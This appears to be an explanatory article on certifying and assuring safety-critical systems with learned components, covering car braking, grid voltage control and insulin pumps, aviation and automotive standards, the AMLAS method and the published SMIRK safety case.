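# Learning-Enabled High-Assurance Systems: Assuring Self-Adaptive Control with Learned Components in Vehicles, Power Grids and Healthcare

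## What is a learning-enabled high-assurance system?

A learning-enabled high-assurance system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cut off an essential service, and which has at least one component trained on data instead of programmed by hand. Because failure can do such harm, its makers must show with evidence that the system is acceptably safe, both before anyone depends on it and for as long as it is in use. Much of the usual evidence is hard to produce for a trained component. Many of these systems also adjust themselves while they run, so they draw on machine learning, safety engineering and research on self-adaptive software. Some terms, especially "adaptive", have different meanings in these three fields.

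### The learned part and the system around it

*MoDALAS* (Langford, Chan and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework for deciding at run time when a vehicle may rely on its trained parts. It defines a learning-enabled component as any functional software component whose behaviour is refined or optimised through training, and a learning-enabled system as any system that contains at least one such component. Its example is an autonomous rover with an object detector trained on camera images. A car with a single trained detector among thousands of hand-written modules also counts.

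The US defence research agency DARPA used a different definition in its *Assured Autonomy* programme, which funded research on military vehicles and similar machines. It describes a component whose behaviour rests on background knowledge that a learning process acquires and updates, while the component operates in a dynamic and unstructured environment. DARPA meant this to cover trained classifiers, control policies found by trial and error, and learned models of how a machine moves. Read strictly, the definition is narrower than Michigan State's because it requires the knowledge to be updated as well as acquired. The Michigan State version is more useful because most learned components in service do not update themselves.

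The *Assurance-based Learning-Enabled CPS* project at Vanderbilt's Institute for Software Integrated Systems, one of the teams in the DARPA programme, gives a simple example. (A cyber-physical system, or CPS, uses computers to sense and act on the physical world.) To build a lane follower, engineers take a neural network suited to images and train it on a stream of road pictures to output what a human driver did at each moment, without specifying what a lane marking is. This avoids the need for a hand-designed image-processing controller, which would be very complex. However, *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Langford, 2022) notes that developers have less direct control over what the model infers.

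The distinction between component and system matters because a component's score does not show how its errors affect the system. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in one image out of a hundred. If the misses fall at random, the next image, taken a few hundredths of a second later, makes up for each of them. If they all fall on one person in a dark coat, the car hits that person, though the detector's score is the same. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point about the newest vehicles and drones, which now include foundation models (very large models trained on broad data and reused for many tasks). Information passes from sensors through learned perception to planning and then to physical action, and uncertainty can get lost or altered at every boundary. A strong benchmark result for one model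 therefore does not establish that the whole system behaves correctly or fails safely.

### Hazard, risk and assurance

Safety engineers give a few ordinary words fixed meanings. Harm is injury to people or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car that does not brake when someone is in its path. Risk combines how often the harm occurs with how severe it is. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of US experts, defines tolerable risk as the level that society accepts in a given context, and a safe system as one whose risk is below that level. Nothing is perfectly safe under this definition, and the tolerable risk for the same aircraft can differ between airline service and war.

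The safety standard can be very high. The committee cites a 2022 fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for commercial jets, so a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

Assurance gives a regulator, a buyer or a passenger good reasons to believe that a system is safe, which is different from the system being safe. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aircraft in the United States, defines safety assurance as all the activities and documents that give sufficient justification that the risks are acceptable. Learned components are often hard to assure in this sense. For example, a learned braking system might well be safer than any human driver before anyone is able to show it.

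"High assurance" has a strict and a loose sense. DARPA's *HACMS* programme, which set out to build vehicle software with machine-checkable proofs, used the term strictly, to mean functionally correct and satisfying appropriate safety and security properties. That requires an exact definition of correct behaviour, which engineers can write for a braking calculation but not for recognising a pedestrian. In the loose sense, a high-assurance system is one whose makers must show with evidence that it is acceptably safe and dependable. This sense fits learned systems better, and it leaves open what kind of evidence is enough.

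### Three systems

A car that brakes automatically for pedestrians is one example of a learning-enabled high-assurance system. A neural network, the learned component, marks the pedestrians in each camera image, and conventional software works out whether the car is about to hit one and applies the brakes. A supervisor makes the system adaptive by tracking visibility and changing the car's driving mode, for instance by lowering its top speed in fog. Missing a pedestrian is a hazard, and so is braking hard for one who is not there, because the car behind may not stop in time. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* is a published safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake with a machine-learning component.

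The distribution grid is the local, lower-voltage part of the electricity network between the substation and people's homes. Rooftop solar panels push its voltage up around midday, and evening demand pulls it down. A learned voltage controller is a neural network that takes voltage measurements along the line and sets how much reactive power the solar inverters absorb or supply. Reactive power is the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing net work, and adjusting it changes the voltage. The controller is typically trained by trial and error on a simulated grid. The adaptive part is software that loads a different approved group of settings when operators re-route the line. The hazard is voltage outside its permitted band, which can damage appliances, trip equipment and cut off customers. A controller that overcorrects can also make the voltage swing.

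A sensor under the skin typically sends an insulin pump for type 1 diabetes a glucose reading every five minutes, and the pump delivers insulin in response. The learned part is a neural network that computes the dose from recent readings and past doses, which researchers have tried on patients. The adaptive part is a routine that retunes a setting, such as the patient's assumed sensitivity to insulin, over days and within fixed limits. Too much insulin can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death, and too little for long enough leads to a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

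These systems differ in what they can do when something goes wrong. The car can usually stop, but the grid controller can't, because customers still need power. The insulin pump can pause only for a while, because a person with type 1 diabetes makes almost no insulin.

### The control loop and the loop around it

Each of the three runs a control loop in which it senses, decides, acts, and then senses again to pick up the effect of its action. Rueß and Burton's white paper *Safe AI* (2022) describes this loop for emergency braking. The sensing stage turns raw camera and radar signals into a context model, a list of the surrounding cars and cyclists with their positions, outlines and directions of motion. The deciding stage compares that model with the car's own course and selects a manoeuvre, and the acting stage applies the brakes. Engineers usually build the sensing stage from neural networks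 and the deciding stage from conventional control software, though they sometimes train the deciding stage as well. The pedestrian brake follows this pattern. In the voltage controller and the insulin pump, the learned part is in the deciding stage, so an error there affects the physical world more directly.

Rueß and Burton also write the safety requirement for the brake in one line. Let S be the set of known safe states and EB(S) the set of states that emergency braking can lead to when it starts in S. Then the requirement is

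EB(S) ⊆ S

so that braking which begins inside the safe set never leaves it. Engineers can often prove such a statement for the braking calculation. The trouble is that the calculation works on the context model and not on the road. If the network has left a pedestrian out of the model, the software computes the right action for an empty street.

A self-adaptive system has another loop around this one. Researchers split such a system into a managed system, which does the work, and a managing system, which changes the managed one when conditions require it. The standard design for the managing system is the MAPE-K loop (monitor, analyse, plan and execute over shared knowledge). *Towards Better Adaptive Systems by Combining MAPE, Control Theory, and Machine Learning* (2021) credits the acronym to Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess. The example below applies the steps, as described in *Applying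 Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021), to a car that drives into fog.

1. Monitor. Software collects data on the managed system and its surroundings, such as image contrast, the detector's confidence and the car's speed, and updates the shared knowledge.
2. Analyse. It evaluates whether the system needs to change. One common device is a utility function, which maps the measured state to a number between 0 (goal not met) and 1 (goal met). In thickening fog the number for "detect pedestrians in time to stop" falls.
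3. Plan. It picks the option that best serves the goals, here a cautious mode with a lower speed limit, and works out the steps from the current configuration to the new one.
4. Execute. It carries out those steps on the managed system.

The four steps share knowledge that includes models of the car and its environment, the goals, and the available configurations. The outer loop acts on the software of the inner loop, which acts on the road.

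In *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015) stress that the required properties have to hold before, during and after an adaptation. For example, changing a vehicle's braking settings in the middle of an emergency stop could be unsafe even if the old and new settings are both safe.

### Four kinds of change

People call a learned system "adaptive" for different reasons. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lists "adaptive model" in its glossary as a synonym for a model that keeps learning. In self-adaptive software, the word usually describes MAPE-K adjustment, which may leave the learned model unchanged. It helps to sort the changes by what engineers can test before the changed system runs.

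A locked model does not change between authorised updates, so the same input gives the same output and the version in service is the one the engineers tested. The pump's network can still give different doses for the same glucose reading, because its inputs also include earlier readings and doses. This use of memory is not learning, since the model itself stays the same.

A manufacturer can also replace the model in a software release. It collects data from the field, retrains the model in its own laboratory, tests the result and ships it. Between releases the model is locked. The FAA holds that each new version has to go through safety assurance, which limits how often a designer can issue one. In medicine, a manufacturer can have some changes approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan describe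 the intended modifications, explain how they will be developed and validated, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each.

The system may instead retune itself or switch among approved configurations, as the car does when it enters its cautious mode. Cheng and colleagues describe target configurations that all satisfy the functional requirements but suit different conditions. Engineers can check every configuration beforehand. Checking the switches is harder, because ten configurations allow ninety different switches, and each might happen at a bad moment.

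Online learning changes the model's parameters while the system is in use. If the insulin pump updated its network's weights every night using that day's readings, after a month each patient would wear a different controller, and nobody would have tested any of them. The FAA concludes that qualifying each version of such a system is impossible and that assurance would therefore have to address the learning itself. It treats these systems as a research topic and notes that they may adapt in ways that degrade their performance.

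Most learned components in use are either locked or changed only when the manufacturer releases a new version. The clearest evidence comes from medicine. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reported in December 2024 that the devices then on the market were locked. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts roughly 1,450 authorised devices and explains that the FDA judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. Advance approval of changes is also rare. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had a predetermined change control plan. There is no equally clear count for cars or power grids.

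### When conditions change and the model does not

Locking a model fixes its behaviour for a given input but does not control which inputs it receives. Engineers therefore state an operational domain, the conditions for which they designed the system and in which they showed it to work. For the car, this means road types, speeds, light and weather; for the grid controller, the layout of the line and the amount of solar power on it; for the pump, the patients' ages and the type of insulin. Rueß and Burton warn that the domain can change over time and expose the system to conditions that the designers neglected.

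Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it processes in use. The FDA calls such a change over time data drift, and its examples include differences between medical practices, changes in patient demographics and disease trends, and new ways of collecting data. Distribution shift can occur even when a system stays within its operational domain. If a carmaker approves its braking system for rain but trained the network on few rainy images, driving in rain is within the domain but unlike most of the training data. The rover built by Langford and colleagues had such a gap by design. Its detector was trained mostly on clear-weather images, but the rover also had to work in a dust cloud.

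So evidence that was sound on the day of approval can become outdated even if the model's parameters don't change. DARPA observes that current assurance approaches assume a system that does not learn and evolve once deployed, and it proposed continual assurance instead. Engineers would provisionally assure safety and correct function at design time, then monitor, update and re-evaluate that assurance in operation as the system and its environment change. Under this approach, approval of the insulin pump would hold only as long as the patients, the sensors and the insulin resemble those in the tests, and a person or an automated system would have to keep checking that they do.

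## Why can it not be certified like conventional safety-critical software?

Continual assurance starts from an existing approval, and engineers have an established method for getting conventional software approved. That method depends on assumptions about how people write programs, several of which do not hold for a trained neural network. The bodies now drafting rules for learned components are trying to replace only the parts of the method that fail.

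### From hazard to tested code

Three standards set out the conventional method. DO-178C applies to software on civil aircraft. IEC 61508 applies to electronic safety systems in industry, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles.

Engineers first list hazards and judge how severe the consequences of each would be, which determines how rigorous the development must be. Aviation has five software levels. A failure at level A could bring down the aircraft, at B it could kill a few people, at C it reduces safety margins and may injure someone, and at E it has no effect on safety. ISO 26262 reverses the lettering, with D the strictest, and engineers using it also consider how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could still avoid harm. Under the strictest of the four levels in IEC 61508, a safety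 function that works continuously must average fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. No practical amount of testing can confirm such a rate for software, so developers must instead show that they did more rigorous development work.

In a car's braking software, for example, the hazard is that the car does not brake for an obstacle. One resulting requirement is that the software commands full braking within a tenth of a second once the distance to the obstacle falls below the stopping distance. Engineers split this into smaller requirements, down to the formula for the stopping distance, and programmers write code for each. Every requirement links to the code that fulfils it, and every piece of code links back to its requirement. The backward links are there to expose code that no requirement explains, since such code may do something nobody wanted.

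Testing then works back up, from single units of code to the assembled software to the whole car. Engineers draw the steps down and up as the two arms of a V and call this the V-model. They write the tests from the requirements, then check how much of the code those tests ran. If a line never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not exist.

### Modified condition/decision coverage

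This last check is structural coverage. At level C of DO-178C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision, such as the one in an "if" statement, come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to give each condition inside a decision both values and show that it can change the outcome by itself while the others stay fixed. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 also rate MC/DC "highly recommended" at their strictest levels.

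Suppose the program should brake the car when there is an obstacle in the path and the car is moving, but a programmer types "or" instead of "and".

| Obstacle in path | Car moving | Correct program ("and") | Faulty program ("or") |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | brake | brake |
| no | yes | do not brake | brake |
| yes | no | do not brake | brake |
| no | no | do not brake | do not brake |

The top and bottom rows are enough to satisfy the level B rule because they make the decision come out both ways, but the faulty program passes both tests. MC/DC needs the top three rows. Comparing "yes, yes" with "no, yes" shows that the obstacle alone can change the decision, and comparing "yes, yes" with "yes, no" shows the same for the car's motion. Either of the two extra rows exposes the mistake. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations, but eleven well-chosen tests can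 be enough for MC/DC.

The measure works because the programmer wrote each condition to distinguish cases they thought mattered, so running all of the code exercises all of those cases.

### What a neural network breaks

*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a study for NASA, traced the aviation process to the idea that engineers must completely specify and verify correct behaviour before a system operates. Engineers can do this for the braking calculation but not for pedestrian recognition, since anybody who had an exact rule for recognising pedestrians could program it and would not need the network. A rough description of a pedestrian soon runs into hard cases, such as a person in a wheelchair, a child on a scooter, someone lying in the road, a figure on a bus advertisement and a reflection in a shop window.

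In place of a complete specification, developers use a performance target and a labelled training set. A target such as detecting 99% of pedestrians within 50 metres does not specify which 1% the network may miss. The training set gives examples of the intended behaviour but does not define it for cases that fall between those examples.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret a network's weights, which limits the links engineers can draw between requirements and implementation. A pedestrian detector with ten million weights has no line of code that handles wheelchairs. Tracing from the implementation back to the requirements fails too. If most of the training pictures showed pedestrians near zebra crossings, the network may have learned to look for the crossing, and no stray piece of code will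 reveal the shortcut.

Structural coverage becomes trivially easy to reach with a neural network. The code that runs a typical network is short. For each artificial neuron, it multiplies the inputs by weights, adds the products, and passes on the sum if it is positive or zero if it is not. The only real decision in this code, whether the sum is positive, has a single condition, and one photograph of an empty road will make it true for some neurons and false for others. A single test can therefore achieve full MC/DC without including a pedestrian. Bezzecchi and colleagues draw the same conclusion for aircraft software.

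Researchers have tried to fix the measure by counting the share of neurons that a set of tests activates. Zheng and colleagues cite evidence that raising this share does not necessarily help find faults. This is unsurprising, since a neuron seldom corresponds to a case that anyone meant to distinguish.

Conventional assurance also relies on small changes having small, traceable effects. When a programmer corrects the stopping-distance formula, traceability links show which requirements and tests the change affects, and the rest of the evidence remains valid. But if the detector misses wheelchair users and developers retrain it with a thousand added pictures of them, every weight can change. The new network may detect wheelchair users but do worse on cyclists at night, and the earlier test results apply only to the old network.

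A tester of ordinary code can pick one speed between 30 and 50 km/h to represent the whole range if the program treats all those speeds alike. Learned models are brittle to small disturbances from sensor noise or deliberate attack (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023, *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*), so one image cannot safely represent others similar to it.

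### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, such as those due to an overheating chip or a programming mistake. A detector may miss a pedestrian in a dark coat without any such fault, with the camera and chip working and the software correctly computing the output from its learned weights.

In 2017, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo identified this gap in an early analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning. They recommended broadening the definition of hazard to include harm from the way people and vehicles interact when nothing has broken. They also found that many of the standard's software techniques assume code written in an ordinary programming language, and proposed stating the purpose of each technique so that developers could achieve it by other means. Where a full specification is missing,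 they suggested using partial ones. For example, a maximum height for pedestrians, though not a full definition, lets conventional software reject some false detections. They were wary of training a single network to handle everything from camera to steering, because the standard assumes a stable structure of separate components.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses much of what ISO 26262 leaves out. It covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns harm from a function that works as built but is inadequate, or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The inadequacy can lie in the specification, such as one that omits wheelchair users, or in performance, such as when low sun blinds the camera. The problem predates machine learning. A conventional radar that ignores stationary objects, to avoid braking for every road sign, may also ignore a stopped lorry.

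Developers who follow ISO 21448 classify driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. For known hazardous scenarios, they improve the function or narrow its operational domain, for example by switching it off in low sun. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation and road driving. This approach fits a learned detector's failures much better than the concept of malfunction in ISO 26262 does. It is less conclusive than tracing requirements to code, however, because developers cannot count the scenarios they have not thought of. ISO/PAS 8800, a later document specific to AI in road vehicles, builds on both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

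### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation has gone furthest in writing a replacement for the parts of conventional certification that do not work for learned components. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, set out an approach called learning assurance in a March 2024 concept paper. It covers all the planned, systematic work needed to establish, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to new data and withstand disturbances.

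Much of the evidence therefore comes from the data rather than the code. For a camera system that finds the runway for a pilot, developers first state the operational domain, including the kinds of runway, the light, the weather and the angles of approach. Somebody then has to verify that the images cover this domain and are labelled correctly. Developers keep records that trace each version of the model back through training to the raw images, which replaces some of the lost traceability. They measure performance on separate data and give a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on its training data. Finally, they show that moving the network from the laboratory's computers to the aircraft's smaller ones has not degraded it. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the resulting process as a W, with a second V for data and learning beneath the ordinary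 one.

The bound is among the hardest items. EASA acknowledged in 2024 that there were not yet accepted ways to meet some objectives for the most critical uses. It would therefore initially accept only learned components with no part at level A or B.

EASA's rules on trustworthy AI remained unfinished in late 2026. The agency made its first formal proposal in November 2025, according to its paper for a September conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The comment period closed in March 2026, and the agency had not issued its responses by 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is to adapt the general framework to particular parts of aviation. EASA (2026) also put a third issue of its concept paper out for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and systems that act with no person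 present.

An industry standard is also running late. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aerospace standards, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019 to write it, and it will be called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for a meeting with the FAA, lists about 1,800 comments from one ballot and a target of June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page showed the standard as still a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

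The first issue will cover only models that developers train offline on labelled examples and then lock, and only up to level C. Neither this standard nor EASA's initial policy therefore covers functions whose failure could directly kill. If the grid's voltage controller were an aircraft component, it would also fall outside the standard, because its developers train it by trial and error. EUROCAE plans a study of that gap for mid-2027.

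Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA also objects that the draft focuses more on the development process than on the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the model itself, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and its behaviour outside the operational domain. It has also preferred to learn from individual cases. One is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is at level D, a pilot makes the decision, and the FAA agreed in writing what evidence it would accept.

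That agreement shows that a learned component can fit into the existing approval process, but it is weak evidence for harder cases. Engineers can check the altitude network against the calculation it imitates at any point they choose, whereas they have no such reference for a pedestrian detector.

### What foundation models add

Learning assurance requires a model with a defined task, a documented data set and a fixed output. Foundation models make all three hard to establish. A developer who buys one usually cannot trace its training data to the source. The model accepts open-ended inputs, so even a performance target is hard to state, and it may give different answers for the same scene. In their October 2026 research agenda, Zheng and colleagues call full verification of general-purpose models "technically remote". They recommend that engineers assure the system around the model instead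 of trying to make the model the trusted part.

In their design, the foundation model turns sensor data into an explicit world model but does not drive. Conventional software reasons over the world model, which resembles the emergency brake's context model but also records relations between objects. A contract at the boundary specifies the assumptions about the foundation model's inputs and the properties its outputs are supposed to satisfy. A world-model entry for a pedestrian would include the supporting evidence, an uncertainty estimate, where and when the entry holds, and the conditions under which the detector is reliable. When those conditions lapse, the entry becomes "unknown". Foundation models may also draft requirements and tests, provided that an independent checker, such as a theorem prover or a simulator, decides whether to accept them.

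This would restore some of what is lost by using a neural network. Test coverage becomes meaningful again if testers count which objects, relations and interactions their scenarios have exercised. Changes also become more local, because engineers need not verify the whole vehicle again if a new model demonstrably satisfies the old contract.

There is a good argument for working at system level, since a car's safety depends on what the car does, but this moves the difficulty with "pedestrian" to the boundary. As Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, a pedestrian missing from the world model makes correct reasoning fail here just as in the emergency brake. Where nobody can prove that the world model matches the street, they fall back on testing. Their proposal also needs a boundary to work with, and some carmakers have removed it. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex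 systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes Tesla's strategy as end-to-end AI from camera data. The agenda cites working examples of separate parts, but it lists assembling those parts into a case for a whole vehicle among the open problems.

### How much of the old process survives

Some engineers think claims of a break with conventional assurance are overstated. Ellis and colleagues sort recent techniques for learning-enabled vehicles into the stages of an ordinary V-model and advise against "radical and impractical changes" to existing practice. SAE International and EUROCAE's draft similarly keeps the functional hazard assessment and leaves the established system-level standards unchanged.

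Much of conventional certification still applies to learned components. Missing a pedestrian is a hazard whether a neural network or a hand-written rule does the detecting, so the analysis that identifies the hazard and ranks its severity doesn't change. Configuration control, which tracks exactly which version of everything is in service, matters more than before because it must now include the training data. Even inside the learned component, the short program that multiplies and adds is ordinary code, and DO-178C works for it. Conventional certification fails mainly at the bottom of the V-model, where engineers would otherwise write detailed requirements, read the code and measure how much of it the tests cover.

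However, fitting a technique into the diagram does not show that it does the job of the one it replaces. Ellis and colleagues note that no framework exists for comparing how thorough and effective the new techniques are. Ullrich and colleagues think the classical V-model is reaching its limits, but they extend it rather than replace it, turning it into a cycle in which data from the field feeds the next round of development. They model the cycle partly on Tesla's practice, in which a new network runs silently in customers' cars, more than 200 triggers pick out likely errors, and engineers retrain the network on the data that comes back. They add that moving the network from silent running to control of the car still requires a safety argument, and that Tesla had given no details of one.

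Redundancy helps only to the extent that the redundant parts do not fail in the same way. Running two copies of a network on separate chips protects against a broken chip, but both copies make the same mistake when given the same image. Two different networks may also fail on the same inputs if they were trained on the same images. Adding a radar to the camera helps more, because fog and darkness affect it less. Aircraft designers can normally develop each of two independent items to a lower assurance level than the function they jointly serve. EASA does not allow that reduction for items inside a learned component, but will reconsider when it has more experience of how such components behave.

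## How is a safety argument built around a learned component?

For conventional software, an engineer can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. The evidence for a learned component is more varied. It includes test scores, records of where the training images came from and proofs about the ordinary software around the network, and someone has to explain why all of it together is enough. An assurance case gives that explanation as a structured written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers also call it a safety case when it deals only with safety. They wrote such cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft long before cars used neural networks.

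### Goals, strategies and evidence

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) as the most used graphical notation for assurance cases. A goal, drawn as a rectangle, is a statement that is either true or false. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals. A solution, drawn as a circle, is a piece of evidence. Context, assumptions and justifications attach at the side, and a hollow diamond marks a goal whose argument is unfinished.

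For the car that brakes for pedestrians, the top goal might be that the brake is acceptably safe on town roads at up to 50 km/h. The context gives the operational domain and the level of risk the maker accepts. The strategy is to address each hazard in turn, which produces two lower goals: the car brakes in time for a pedestrian in its path, and it does not brake hard when nobody is there.

The first of these claims splits again, into one claim for each step of the control loop. The network must report a pedestrian at least 25 metres ahead, and the evidence is its score on images the developers did not use in training. The software must then apply full braking within half a second, which timing tests can show. Finally, the car must stop in the distance left, and the evidence is brake tests on a track. One assumption is that the tyres can slow the car at 7 metres per second squared. At 50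 km/h, the car covers 7 metres in the half second and 14 more while braking, so it stops within 21 metres. On a wet road that allows only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 31 metres and would hit a pedestrian detected at 25 metres, even though all the evidence was accurate. Stating the assumption as a separate element of the argument lets a reviewer challenge it.

### The six stages of AMLAS

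AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety argument around one learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. At the end of each stage, engineers fill in a ready-made argument pattern with what they produced at that stage.

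1. Scoping. Engineers start from the safety requirements for the whole system and decide which of them the learned component has to carry. They word these without mentioning machine learning. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position. If a radar catches some of the same failures, the component's share can be lighter.
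2. Safety requirements for the model. Engineers translate the first set into something they can measure in the model's output, covering both performance and robustness. "Correct position" might become a rule that the box drawn around a pedestrian is at most 10% larger than the smallest box that would fit. Experts then review the rules, or simulate a system that obeys them to see whether it behaves safely.
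3. Data. Engineers write requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data. They produce three separate sets (for development, internal testing and verification), a log of their decisions, and the results of checking the data against the requirements. For a road-sign reader, 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction make 16,856 combinations, and a systematic check shows which ones have no pictures.
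4. Learning. The outputs are the model, a log that justifies the main design choices, and the internal test results. A model that fails sends the engineers back to the data or the requirements.
5. Verification. People sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on the verification data, prove properties of it mathematically, or do both. Every requirement needs at least one such check. A log must also show how the team kept the verification data away from the developers, who might otherwise fix the particular images and not the weakness behind them.
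6. Deployment. Engineers install the model in the vehicle and test the whole in realistic scenarios. They also list the errors they expect from the model and design a response to each. If they tested the detector only in daylight, the car has to measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

Most of the difficulty of specifying "pedestrian" falls in the second stage. Hawkins and colleagues call this difficulty a "semantic gap". AMLAS requires engineers to record how they bridged the gap, but it can't establish whether they did so correctly.

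The method also covers only the component, is mainly for models trained offline on labelled examples, and assumes that the system-level requirements are right. It requires arguments that the test platform resembles the real vehicle and that any mathematical model used in a proof matches the actual network, but gives no guidance on making either argument. A component's safety case therefore also needs a safety case for the whole vehicle. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and similar machines, points out that individually verified components can fail to form a trustworthy system because their assumptions or interfaces are incompatible. In the braking example, this would happen if the brake software relied on detection at 25 metres but the detector's evidence covered only distances up to 20 metres.

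### A published case: SMIRK

Few companies publish their safety cases in full, so the most useful one to study is for a demonstrator called SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that a group of Swedish companies and research institutes built in a simulator. The group also wrote a complete AMLAS case for SMIRK's learned part. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* describes the 34 documents and data sets that AMLAS calls for.

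When the radar in SMIRK detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then tries to reject false alarms. Its main part is a second network that learned to compress and rebuild the training images. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a large error suggests that the image contains something the first network never trained on. Simple rules also help, such as rejecting pedestrians that appear to be above the ground. If the safety cage does not reject the detection, the car brakes at full power.

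SMIRK's developers identified two hazards. The system can miss a pedestrian, which can be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It can also brake for something that isn't there, which can be fatal too and leaves the driver almost no chance to intervene. The top requirement is therefore that SMIRK starts emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The developers broke this requirement down into numerical limits for the detector.

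The data came from the simulator. Eight human figures each crossed or walked along a road in 616 ways, giving 4,928 scenarios, and five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes, crossed it in 100 more scenarios. Three figures went into the development data, two into the internal test data and three into the verification data, so no figure appeared in two sets. Engineers from a company that had not helped to build the model ran the verification on 208,884 images.

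| Requirement | Limit applied | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector fails the third requirement without the cage but passes all four with it, and the verification engineers concluded that SMIRK meets its requirements. The cage reduced false detections but also made the system miss more people. It added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved a single figure, a male construction worker. The cage was designed to reject unfamiliar inputs, and it probably rejected this figure because the training data had no construction worker.

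The last row deserves the most attention because it is the only one of the four requirements that limits repeated misses of the same person. The developers first required that 99% of five-image runs contain at most one miss, which allows 1% of runs to break the rule, but they checked the results against a 3% limit. The measured 2.3% meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. The discrepancy may be only an editing slip, but the conclusion that SMIRK meets its requirements depends on which limit applies.

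The developers then tested the whole system in 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with plain shapes, and repeated them with small random changes. The car braked for every pedestrian, including the construction worker in all four of his scenarios, and never for a shape. It still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25. In one, a person 20 metres away ran towards the car while it was travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking barely slowed it. Both collisions count as passes because the requirement is to start braking, not to avoid the collision.

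The case is also narrow by design. It covers at most one upright pedestrian, on a rural single-lane road with no other traffic, in clear daylight and at up to 70 km/h. It leaves out people sitting or lying on the road, as well as deliberate attacks. The developers warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle. They also think simulated data is weakest for the things a car should not brake for. This is easy to believe, because the simulated objects are cubes and cones, while a real road has dogs and wind-blown bags. Their evidence is good for what it covers, but it mostly shows how much work a safety case needs even under ideal conditions, and how much a reader can find wrong when the whole case is public.

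### What the road-vehicle standards ask for

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), makes a safety argument central to assuring AI in cars. It sets out principles and leaves each project to build its own assurance argument, on the grounds that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements on the process or the product.

A carmaker that follows the document derives safety requirements for the AI system and analyses its data sets for safety problems. It then verifies the system, studies the causes of its errors, and judges how far to trust the software tools used in training. After launch it collects field data and periodically re-evaluates the safety argument. The hazard analysis is done separately, for the whole vehicle. ISO limits the scope to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. The document does not cover particular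 methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail, or specify how many images a data set needs.

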